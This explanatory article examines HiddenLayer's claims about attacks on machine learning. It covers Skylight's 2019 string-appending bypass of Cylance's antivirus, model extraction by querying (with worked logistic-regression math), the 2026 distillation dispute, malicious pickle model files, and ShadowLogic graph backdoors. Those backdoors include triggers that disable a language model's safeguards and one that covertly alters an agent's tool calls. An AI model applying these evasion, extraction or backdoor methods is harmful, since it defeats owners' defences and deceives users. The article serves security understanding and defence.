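# Chris Sestito and HiddenLayer on model theft, backdoors and attacks on deployed AI

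## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus

Chris "Tito" Sestito is the co-founder and chief executive of HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security software for AI systems. He began as a malware analyst at US Foods, a food distributor, and then joined Cylance, which made an antivirus product built on machine learning. He rose from analyst to head of research there over about five years, and stayed for about a year and a half after BlackBerry bought the company in early 2019. He then worked at two more security companies, Agari and Qualys. Sestito told the podcast Sales Bluebird in April 2023 that Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns had made the same moves with him. The three founded HiddenLayer in 2022. The company has since raised $100 million (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

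In interviews and talks, Sestito argues that companies deploy machine learning models without protecting them, and that outsiders can copy, fool or tamper with those models without the owners noticing. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He traces his conviction to 2019, when a way of getting malware past Cylance's model became public. The episode is a good introduction to the vocabulary because it is unusually well documented and the product simply took in a file and returned a number.

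A *model* here is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called *weights*. During *training*, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on known examples, which for an antivirus model are harmful and harmless files. *Inference time* is the period after training, when the model runs on a customer's computer and scores files that were not among the examples.

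*Poisoning* a model means slipping misleading files into its training examples. A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only on a chosen signal, called the *trigger*, such as a phrase that makes any file pass as safe. Other attacks leave the model unchanged. *Evasion* means altering an input, such as a piece of malware, so that the model misclassifies it. *Extraction*, or model theft, means copying a model by sending it inputs, recording its outputs and training a copy, called a *surrogate model*, on those records. In an *inference attack*, as most researchers use the term, the attacker uses the model's responses to learn something hidden, such as whether a certain person's record was among the training examples. The term can be confusing because evasion and extraction also happen at inference time.

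What happened to Cylance was evasion.

### How the bypass worked

Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published the method in a blog post, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, on 18 July 2019. The company's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, did the work with a colleague, Shahar Zini, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The two said they had no expertise in AI. They chose Cylance because the product was publicly available and had a strong reputation.

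Because the researchers worked on their own copy of the product, they could switch on detailed logging and see the score it gave each file, from -1000 for the most malicious to 1000 for the most harmless. They tested Mimikatz, a tool that hackers use to steal Windows passwords, with a single byte changed. It scored -852. The researchers gave Cylance credit for this because they thought more than half of rival products would have missed the altered file.

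The researchers then took the program apart. Cylance had scrambled its code, but not well enough to hide the structure, and the company's patent filings and public talks helped explain how it worked. The model was encrypted inside one of the product's library files. Decrypting and studying it might have taken weeks, so the researchers wrote a small program that used Cylance's own libraries to load the encrypted model file and compute a score. The result was -0.852764 on a scale from -1 to 1, the same figure as in the log. They could then score any file as often as they liked and follow the calculation as it ran.

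That calculation starts with the properties of a program file: the number and names of its sections, whether its checksum is correct, the text strings inside it, and many more. The engine compares the file's time stamp alone with 3,523 ranges of dates. From all this it builds a list of 7,000 numbers, the features, and after some rescaling it multiplies the list by three matrices in turn. The first turns 7,000 numbers into 256, the second turns those into another 256, and the third leaves one. If *x* is the list of features, *A*, *B* and *C* are the matrices, and *f* stands for a function that squeezes each result into a fixed range, then

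score = *f*(*C* · *f*(*B* · *f*(*A* · *x*)))

The matrices are the weights. An attacker can get a better score without changing them by finding some part of *x* that is easy to change and that raises the score.

A second mechanism could overrule this score. Cylance kept a list of a few dozen exceptions, each describing a family of programs, and if a file's features were close enough to an entry, that entry determined the verdict. Skylight's researchers considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs but decided against it because they would have had to match thousands of features, some very hard to alter. However, one entry, named after an online game, gave them a clue. They guessed that Cylance had added the game after false alarms and had later retrained the main model to recognise it. If so, the main model might now be biased towards anything that resembled the game.

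Text strings are the easiest property of a program to imitate. Cylance's engine looked up every string it found in a large table, and each match changed some of the features. So the researchers bought the game, extracted about five megabytes of strings from its main file, and appended them to the altered Mimikatz. The score went from -852 to 999. They then removed the strings that were not in Cylance's table, which cut the addition to 60 kilobytes. Malware with these strings appended ran unhindered on virtual machines with Cylance installed.

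At a Sydney conference in September, Skylight identified the game as Rocket League and released the list of strings. Other games, including Fortnite, also worked.

### Success rates, repair and the word "universal"

Skylight tried the strings on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and reported success with all ten. It then collected 384 malicious files from online repositories and appended the strings to them several times. Cylance's antivirus marked 340 of the files (88.54%) as harmless.

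Other sources report lower bypass rates. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice issued on 1 August by the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, puts the reported rate at about 85%. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gives 84%. Perhaps these figures come from runs in which Skylight added the strings only once. Cylance told CERT that the bypass worked 50% of the time in its internal testing. Nobody can say how far that contradicts Skylight's results without knowing which files Cylance used. CERT did not think the difference mattered much, since even at 50% an attacker would need little effort to append text to the malware and would not have to rewrite it.

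Cylance objected to Skylight calling its method a "universal bypass". The company admitted a problem on the day of the post, but three days later it said that the technique got past one anti-malware component of the product "in certain circumstances", a reply quoted in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*. Cylance was right that the bypass was not literally universal, as 44 of Skylight's 384 files still failed to get through. Skylight used the term more loosely, to mean one fixed recipe that works on almost any malicious program without tailoring. Such a recipe would be valuable to a criminal even if it worked only half the time. Cylance's claim that only one component had failed also seems to conflict with Skylight's test on machines running the product, where no other component stopped the malware. Skylight did not describe the settings on those machines, so some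 doubt remains.

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair. Skylight gave Cylance no warning, which Loeb called completely irresponsible. Skylight did withhold the name of the game and the strings for seven weeks, but its post described the method closely enough that a capable attacker could have repeated the work in the meantime. Cylance was gracious, at least in public, and in its statement to CERT it thanked researchers who disclose flaws responsibly.

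Cylance announced a fix on 21 July. It added checks to the part of the software that reads files, to catch manipulated features before they could affect the score. It also changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Customers whose files Cylance scored in the cloud got the fix immediately, while software on customers' own machines was to follow within days. Cylance told CERT that it had fully fixed the flaw. On 7 September Skylight reported that the bypass still worked against the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was safe, but they could not check this.

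CERT expected the repair to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution. Cylance's model was a neural network, similar in general design to networks that researchers had already fooled in face recognition and in the vision systems of self-driving cars. Removing the weakest features from those networks does not help for long, because an attacker can spread small changes over the rest. CERT therefore thought Cylance's remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering. But a program file, unlike a photograph, has to keep working after it is altered, and CERT acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether this limits attackers much. The bypass suggests that it may not, because text added to the end of a file does not affect how the program runs.

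CERT recommended that users add further layers of detection, for example on the mail server or the company network, and urged developers to keep older methods such as signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning. Skylight had drawn the same lesson. Cylance's competitor Elastic did too, writing in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that enough work will defeat any single protective component, whether or not it uses machine learning.

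### The bypass as HiddenLayer's founding story

Sestito said on Sales Bluebird that Cylance's model for Windows was hit in 2019 by "an adversarial machine learning attack" rather than a traditional attack through the network. Sestito, by his own account vice president of research and intelligence at the time, led the response with Ballard and Burns. Once things had settled, the three agreed that anyone who built machine learning into a product would face the same problem. He gave much the same account in Genealogy of Cybersecurity's *Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas*, another podcast from 2023.

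Sestito did not mention Skylight in either interview. Malcolm Harkins, HiddenLayer's chief security and trust officer, named the blog post as the founding event in an interview with ReversingLabs (2025), a software security company. He said the founders spent months on the problem, and that BlackBerry used significant resources and lost some customer renewals and some revenue. Harkins had held the same post at Cylance but had left by then, so his account is second-hand. The months of work need not conflict with a three-day repair, since a quick patch can come long before a properly retrained model.

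Every independent account attributes the attack to Skylight Cyber. HiddenLayer's company page refers only to "attackers" who exploited the model, and Harkins spoke of "threat actors", a term security people mostly use for criminals and spies, although he had just called them a research organisation. One of the independent accounts is in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Its editors sort the cases into incidents and exercises, and they list the Cylance bypass as an exercise with Skylight as the actor. They wrote the entry in December 2020, before HiddenLayer existed. HiddenLayer now supplies MITRE with examples and uses the catalogue's terms in its own alerts, though Sestito said the company had no part in creating ATLAS.

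The "incident" label is only a rough guide. MITRE also counts as an incident a researcher's entry into a badly configured code repository at Clearview AI, a face recognition company. The Cylance entry is also partly inaccurate, because MITRE writes that the list of exceptions overruled the main model, a route that Skylight had considered and dropped. But the catalogue does include cases in which criminals evaded a model. Two people in China fooled a face recognition check at a tax office and collected $77 million through false invoices. In 2022, the makers of phishing websites altered company logos and got past the model that a commercial detector used to spot imitations, but other parts of the detector caught the sites.

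No criminal use of the Cylance bypass has come to light. Sestito described none in either interview. When the host of Sales Bluebird asked what attackers want, he spoke only of what the method makes possible, saying that bypassing a model like Cylance's "will allow you to get other malware samples through to execute". HiddenLayer likewise writes of files that "could" infect every Cylance customer, and CERT's notice mentions no use by criminals. Criminals may still have used it, since malware that gets past an antivirus product leaves no alert, and in September anyone could download the strings while the home edition was still vulnerable to them.

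The evidence is of a demonstration by researchers, but a listener who hears only the podcast version will probably picture a break-in with victims. Sestito's word "attack" is still a fair description of how July 2019 must have felt inside Cylance. A stranger had published a working method without notice, and the response team had to assume that criminals were reading it. Skylight used the word too. OODA Loop's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is ‘Goodware’* quotes Skylight's Ashkenazy calling the bypass "a world-first, proven global attack" on a security company's machine learning.

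HiddenLayer's other label for the event, "inference attack", is harder to defend. Sestito did not apply it to Cylance in the two interviews, but it appears in the founding story on the company page, and Harkins went further, saying the researchers had been able to "infer the weights". The researchers did not need to infer them, because the weights came with the product, in a file that they first ran as it was and later decrypted. They did learn a few things by feeding in files and reading the scores, such as the range of the scale and whether their guess about the game was right. But the guess came from reading the list of exceptions, and the choice of strings came from Cylance's table. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the bypass as an adversarial example, a form of evasion in which an input is altered to fool a model.

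HiddenLayer uses "inference attack" loosely. Sestito applies it to almost any attempt to learn from a running model's answers, including the early stages of evasion and theft. The company page calls a bypass an inference attack, then a few paragraphs later lists inference, bypass, extraction and model theft as separate dangers.

Harkins told ReversingLabs that protection at inference time would have let Cylance detect and prevent the bypass. HiddenLayer's first product of this kind monitored a deployed model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. But Skylight's researchers called the scoring function from their own program on their own computers. They were choosing which parts of Cylance's software to run, so they could easily have left out even a built-in monitor. Monitoring might have helped later, on customers' machines, by flagging programs with game text added to the end, and Cylance's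 new checks on incoming files did something similar.

The case for monitoring is stronger when the model stays with its owner. In 2021, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own cloud-based malware detectors. They had no access to its weights, but they took apart the software on the user's side that measures each file, as MITRE records. They had the detector label a large collection of files, trained a surrogate model on the labels, and used the surrogate to work out how to disguise malware. Most of the disguised files got past the real detector. The labelling went through Kaspersky's servers, where someone could have noticed it.

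## Stealing a model by asking it questions

The Kaspersky researchers didn't need the detector's weights, because a surrogate trained on its answers was good enough to practise on. Sestito means the same method when he talks about model theft. On Genealogy of Cybersecurity he illustrated it with Google's targeted advertising, an example he said he had come up with on the spot. A thief opens a Google account, browses the web (the input) and records which adverts appear (the output). The thief then automates this to collect enough examples to train a surrogate that picks the same adverts.

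This would probably work badly against the real Google. The advert a visitor sees depends partly on advertisers' bids and on what Google already knows about the visitor, and the thief can't see either. A surrogate might learn that people who read about tents see adverts for tents, but it would probably miss the parts of the system that took Google's research to build.

In Sestito's other, more realistic example, a card company uses a model to block fraudulent purchases as they happen. An attacker buys stolen card numbers on the dark web, makes a series of carefully measured purchases and notes which ones go through. The attacker is trying to find the *decision boundary*, the line between what the model approves and what it blocks. Sestito thought an attacker might even train a second model by trial and error to choose the next purchase. He told Sales Bluebird that HiddenLayer's first paying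 customer was a financial company that was worried about fraudulent transactions and already knew someone was abusing its models. He did not name the company or describe the abuse.

He gives two motives for copying a model. One is to benefit from somebody else's research for very little money. The other is to prepare a further attack out of the owner's sight by practising on the copy, as the Kaspersky researchers did. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues listed both motives in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), long before HiddenLayer existed, along with a third, which is to learn about the owner's private training data.

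### What the answers give away

Suppose a bank scores each card purchase with a very simple model that has two features. The first, *x*₁, is how far the purchase exceeds the customer's usual amount, in hundreds of dollars. The second, *x*₂, is the number of other purchases in the past hour. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a fixed number called the bias, and converts the total into a probability of fraud:

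*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

This is a *logistic* model. An attacker who knows the formula but not the three numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can run it backwards. The natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), called the log-odds, equals the total *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. So the attacker sends three queries and converts the answers:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | Log-odds (about) |
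|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.076 | −2.5 |

With both features at zero, the total is just the bias, so *b* is −3. Raising *x*₁ to 1 lifts the total from −3 to −1, so *w*₁ is 2. Raising *x*₂ to 1 instead lifts it from −3 to −2.5, so *w*₂ is 0.5. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out which purchases will get through without asking the bank anything more. If the bank blocks any purchase scoring above 0.5, a customer's first purchase of the hour will get through as long as it is less than $150 above the usual amount.

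A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as each adds an equation that the others don't imply. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic models they had trained. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every test. At Google's prices at the time, such a theft would have cost less than ten cents. Training a model on more data does not increase the number of queries needed to copy it. The group also extracted models from Amazon's live service, targeting only models in its own accounts. One that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

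### Why larger models cost more to copy

An obvious defence is to return only the decision, "approved" or "blocked", without the probability. The attacker then learns only which side of the boundary a purchase is on, but can still find the boundary by testing the midpoint between an approved purchase and a blocked one, then repeatedly halving the gap. Ten steps locate one point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance, and the attacker needs several such points. Even then the weights remain uncertain, because weights of 4 and 1 with a bias of −6 would block exactly the same purchases as the bank's real numbers, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants to get past the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only these decisions could still match a model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

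Sestito's card thief is in this position, or a worse one. The thief cannot control a cardholder's usual spending, and a stolen card may stop working after a few odd purchases. The thief probably learns roughly what the limits are, which may be all a thief wants.

Neural networks are even harder to copy because they have many more unknowns and the equations no longer have a tidy solution. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters almost perfectly, but they relied on the probabilities it returned. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied networks from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 *neurons*, units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result only if it is positive. The decision boundary bends where a neuron switches on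 or off. The researchers searched for these bends, grouped those from the same neuron, and used them to work out its weights, one layer at a time.

They recovered every neuron that was active more than about 1% of the time. The copies gave the same label as the originals on between 98.5% and 100% of 100,000 test inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not the pictures of digits and clothes that the networks had learned to recognise. The networks had only about 14,000 parameters, but copying the four-layer ones took some 5 billion queries, or two months at a thousand queries a second. The six-layer ones took more than 100 billion, or over three years at the same rate. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit any input.

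Depth alone makes a model harder to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same researchers, shows that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off to learn its weights. The chance of seeing this shrinks exponentially as layers are added. On these figures, the method is far from being able to extract a commercial language model with billions of weights.

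Anyone who wants to copy a large model therefore gives up on the exact weights and trains a surrogate on its answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats this as a separate family of attacks from equation-solving and identifies two difficulties specific to it, choosing a design for the copy and gathering training data efficiently. The surrogate imitates the original where it has seen examples but may answer differently elsewhere. Sestito describes the copy of the advertising model as trained to "come up with the same results", which is accurate for a small model but optimistic for a large one.

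### Attack tools as a commodity

Sestito argues that attacks like these no longer take expertise. He said on Genealogy of Cybersecurity that HiddenLayer had counted 26 automated attack tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around the same time, he said on Sales Bluebird that there were over 30, and that even a "script kiddie", someone who runs attacks that other people wrote, could use them. He compared the situation to the early 2000s, when Metasploit and similar programs let users pick ready-made break-in methods from a menu.

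He is right that the software is free and easy to find. Tramèr and colleagues published their code in 2016, and IBM Research's open-source *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* covers extraction as well as evasion, poisoning and inference attacks. But IBM built the toolbox to help developers defend their own models. The count of 26 does not separate tools like this from ones a criminal would choose, or show how many can copy a model.

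The comparison with Metasploit also overstates what the tools can do. A Metasploit attack exploits a known flaw in a known program, and it will usually work on any machine whose owner has not fixed it. Someone copying a model has to start again with each target: get access, choose the inputs, pay for the queries and guess at a suitable design for the surrogate. These steps are easy for a small model that returns probabilities, so Sestito's claim holds up well there, but for a large model they are most of the work.

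Since 2023, AI has made the programming easier. Ito and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help write and debug their attack, but it did not reduce the number of queries they needed, which was 5 billion.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

The accusations of model theft that made news in 2026 were against large companies and concerned *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Technically the student is a surrogate, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, uses "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" for the same thing. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is mostly about distilling another company's model without permission.

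In February the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it had saved them a good deal of time and money.

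Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it does not show that the main charge is wrong.

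China rejected the charge. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry replied, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), that everyone distils and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The replies differ slightly, since the foreign ministry played down the borrowing while the commerce ministry defended it.

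Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published in November. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a way to measure how much distillation contributed.

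In a small-scale example from one of the documents, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. That model already had 72 billion weights and general training, so the o1 answers could only add to what it had learned. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled copies fall short of the originals but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

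Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and using fraudulent accounts is a further violation, but people disagree about whether distillation is theft.

Sestito does not appear to have commented on the dispute. HiddenLayer came closest in June, when it welcomed a White House memorandum directing national security officials to protect AI systems against malicious distillation. In *Learn from our AI Security Experts*, the company wrote that security teams had been dealing with this problem for years, and it recommended the kinds of monitoring and model scanning that it sells.

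Sestito deserves some credit for describing copying by query in 2023 as a cheap way to benefit from a rival's research. Three years later, governments were arguing about it. But the thief he described needed "very little resources", while the companies in the advisory had engineers, thousands of accounts and large models of their own to improve.

### Watching the queries or hardening the model

HiddenLayer defends against copying with *query monitoring*, which means watching a model's inputs and outputs. It first sold this as "machine learning detection and response". Sestito said it can alert the owner when somebody is tracing the decision boundary, working out which features matter most or trying to recreate the model. He also said HiddenLayer does not need to see the customer's raw data or the model's algorithm.

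Its chances depend on how many queries the attacker needs. The three purchases in the worked example would not stand out in a bank's ordinary traffic. A search that uses only labels leaves more evidence, such as a run of nearly identical purchases closing in on a limit, and 5 billion queries would be hard to miss. An owner who withholds the probabilities therefore makes copying easier to detect, because the attacker has to send more queries.

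Attackers can respond by spreading their queries across many accounts and services. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies divided their requests among cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. No single provider then sees the whole pattern. The agencies advised American companies to pool their observations and look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers, which would spoil the training data but also give worse answers to any honest customer mistakenly suspected. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies' efforts to detect misuse have had "mixed success", partly because the companies also want their products to be easy to use.

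The alternative to monitoring is *hardening*, which means changing the model so that attacks work less well. A developer might train it on disguised malware or remove the features that are easiest to fake. Sestito said HiddenLayer does not love this approach because it is "highly invasive" and makes the model more expensive, and because a company with many kinds of model needs a separate solution for each. The last point is a good one. He told Sales Bluebird that some organisations build a new model for every customer every night, and hardening all of those by hand would be impractical.

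Yet Cylance's repair in 2019, when Sestito led the response, was largely hardening. It was invasive and did not fix the problem everywhere at once, but it addressed a weakness in the model itself. Monitoring for people exploiting that weakness would have left it in place.

Sestito's account of why attackers copy models implies a further limit to monitoring. The owner can see the queries used to build a surrogate, but not what the attacker then does with it. The attacker can test thousands of disguised inputs on the surrogate and may send the real model only the one that works, which looks like any other query. If the monitor misses the collection stage, it has little chance of detecting the attack later. Hardening the model still helps at that point, because an input that fools an imperfect copy must also fool the original for the attack to succeed.

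Each method covers part of what the other misses. Sestito preferred monitoring, which was also what his company was selling, but he was open to some forms of hardening. In the same interview, he said HiddenLayer was working on a product for developers to use while building a model. It would warn them which of their choices would leave the model open to a particular attack and recommend changes.

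## ShadowLogic and tampered model files

Sestito warned on Genealogy of Cybersecurity that a model may already be compromised when its owner gets it, whereas monitoring and hardening both rely on it being sound at that point. He estimated that about 90% of new models start from one that somebody else has trained, which a data scientist typically downloads from a public *repository*, a website such as Hugging Face where people share models. For instance, a team building a face recognition system might start with a general image classifier called ResNet and train it further on faces. Sestito said HiddenLayer had found over 500 compromised models on such sites, and that neither antivirus software nor the tools that watch a company's computers for suspicious behaviour would detect them.

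He did not say how HiddenLayer had counted the 500 or what qualified a model as compromised. He probably meant malicious code, since he described HiddenLayer's scanner as checking for tampering at the code level.

### Malicious code in downloaded models

Although a model is mostly weights, its file can carry a virus, usually because it is saved in *pickle*, a format that Python programmers use to save almost anything to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and a computer that loads the file follows them. If an attacker has added an instruction to run some other program, the computer follows that too.

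Safer formats exist, such as SafeTensors, which stores only weights and cannot run code. But *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 21% of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month came only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most popular. Users downloaded these pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month.

The best independent count of malicious files comes from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). Ali and Case loaded and ran 145,000 models uploaded to three repositories between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and recorded what each one did to the computer. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all from Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the models. That is about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,000 models there and found 105 more malicious ones.

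Ali and Case describe only four of these 146 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a language model and gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. Many of the others may be tests or demonstrations. When Ali and Case ran 84 supposedly malicious files from an existing research collection, 23 did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text.

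Broader definitions give much larger numbers. By April 2025, Hugging Face's partner Protect AI, which also sells model scanning, had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025). Its earlier scan of over 400,000 models found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code when loaded or used. Some legitimate models need to run code, so this ability alone doesn't show that a model is harmful.

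Sestito's figure of 500 malicious models is hard to judge without knowing what he counted as malicious. At the rate Ali and Case found, a repository would need about 1.3 million models to contain 500 malicious ones, and Hugging Face was much smaller than that in 2023. The figure is probably too high if it counts only files built to do harm, unless these were more common then. It is quite plausible if it counts any file that could run unexpected code.

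His complaint about existing defences holds up better. Hugging Face's own scans had missed 1,347 of Protect AI's 3,354 models. Even specialised scanners do badly, because most of them search files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. They can miss attacks that use other functions, and they often flag harmless models that use listed ones. Ali and Case ran four such scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 between them, of which the researchers confirmed eight by hand. Their own tool, which runs each model and monitors its behaviour, caught five of the eight, so their count of 41 is probably somewhat low. They did not test HiddenLayer's scanner.

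### A backdoor without malicious code

In *ShadowLogic*, published on 10 October 2024, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner of HiddenLayer described a way to tamper with a model that does not need malicious code in the usual sense. They left the model's weights alone and changed its *computational graph*, the stored description of which operations the model performs and in what order.

The graph of the bank's fraud model from the previous section only multiplies, adds, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose someone adds a branch that checks whether the customer has made exactly 17 other purchases in the past hour and, if so, replaces the result with zero. The original model would put the probability of fraud above 99% and block the purchase, but the altered model lets it through. Its weights and bias are unchanged, and it scores every other purchase exactly as before. The attacker did not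 need to retrain the model or have the bank's data.

A scanner that looks for dangerous functions won't find any in the added branch, because the branch does only ordinary arithmetic. A tool like Ali and Case's would probably miss the branch too, since giving a wrong answer doesn't require opening files or contacting other computers.

Wickens and colleagues demonstrated the method on three models. The first was ResNet, and the trigger was a red square in the corner of the picture. They list 11 pictures of dogs, a parachute, a hammer and other subjects. The altered model gave all 11 their usual labels when they were clean, but labelled them all "tench", a kind of fish, when they carried the square. The original model still labelled the marked pictures correctly, so the square alone did not cause the errors. A second version used the model's own output as the trigger, changing every "German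 shepherd" result to "Pomeranian".

The researchers then altered YOLO, a system that finds objects in video and often runs in smart cameras, so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Finally, they made Phi-3, Microsoft's small language model, respond to a trigger word with "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". The branch only substituted that sentence for the model's reply and did not jailbreak the model.

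HiddenLayer's researchers have since extended the idea twice. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed that a trigger can switch off a language model's safeguards, so it answers many harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) showed that a backdoor can secretly change the requests an AI agent sends to outside tools while the agent's replies to the user look normal.

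These demonstrations show that the attack is feasible in several kinds of model, but not how common it is. Eleven pictures are also too few to tell how often a trigger might go off by accident. There is little evidence from real repositories. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report that Protect AI's scanner had flagged suspicious branches in models on Hugging Face. They knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger one of these branches.

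Sestito does not appear to have commented publicly on ShadowLogic. The launch statement from HiddenLayer (2024) quotes Tom Bonner, one of the three researchers and the company's vice president of research. Sestito's podcast warning came the year before, and the compromised models he mentioned were not examples of ShadowLogic.

### What fine-tuning does to the backdoor

Companies that download a model often *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can weaken or erase a backdoor an attacker trained into them, but it does not remove a branch from the graph. HiddenLayer said at the launch that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, although Wickens and colleagues reported no test of this.

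In *Persistent Backdoors*, written for HiddenLayer ten months later, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested backdoors in a small model that decides whether a picture contains a person. They again used a red square as the trigger. For comparison, they made a conventional backdoor by training the model on pictures of people that carried the square and the label "not person". They then fine-tuned both versions on clean data.

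| Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Attacker's answer on marked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Conventional backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the conventional backdoor completely. Ring and Divyanshu write only that it more than halved the backdoor's success, but even the original model gives the attacker's answer on 36.2% of marked pictures. The backdoor was weak to begin with, though, and a better one might have lasted longer. This one failed on a quarter of the marked pictures and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary ones by nine points, which an owner might well notice.

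The result for ShadowLogic is convincing but unsurprising. It is less clear whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning in language models. Schulz and colleagues did not test this and say only that persistence is plausible. Childress and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that ShadowLogic survived a full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Neither of HiddenLayer's posts on image models describes such an experiment. Childress and colleagues may have confused it with a very similar one that they attribute to Langford and colleagues, whose backdoor in a model's structure still worked 96.2% of the time after they reset and retrained all the weights.

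### Which files are at risk

An attacker must be able to alter the file that the victim runs. An outsider cannot do this to a model that stays on its developer's servers, but could publish an altered copy of a model on a repository or break into a company's model storage.

The file also has to contain a graph, so the backdoors that Wickens and colleagues call "format-agnostic" work only in formats that store one, such as ONNX, TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO. ONNX is a common format for finished models. Unlike pickle, it does not run arbitrary code on loading, so people often consider it safe, but Ring and Divyanshu are right that this does not protect against an added branch.

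SafeTensors protects against ShadowLogic if the user loads the weights into code from a trusted source. A SafeTensors file holds only weights, so the code supplies the graph, and an attacker who controls only the file can't add a branch to it. But some people publish the code along with the weights, and a user who runs both is trusting the publisher for the graph too. Even with trusted code, the weights can carry a conventional backdoor.

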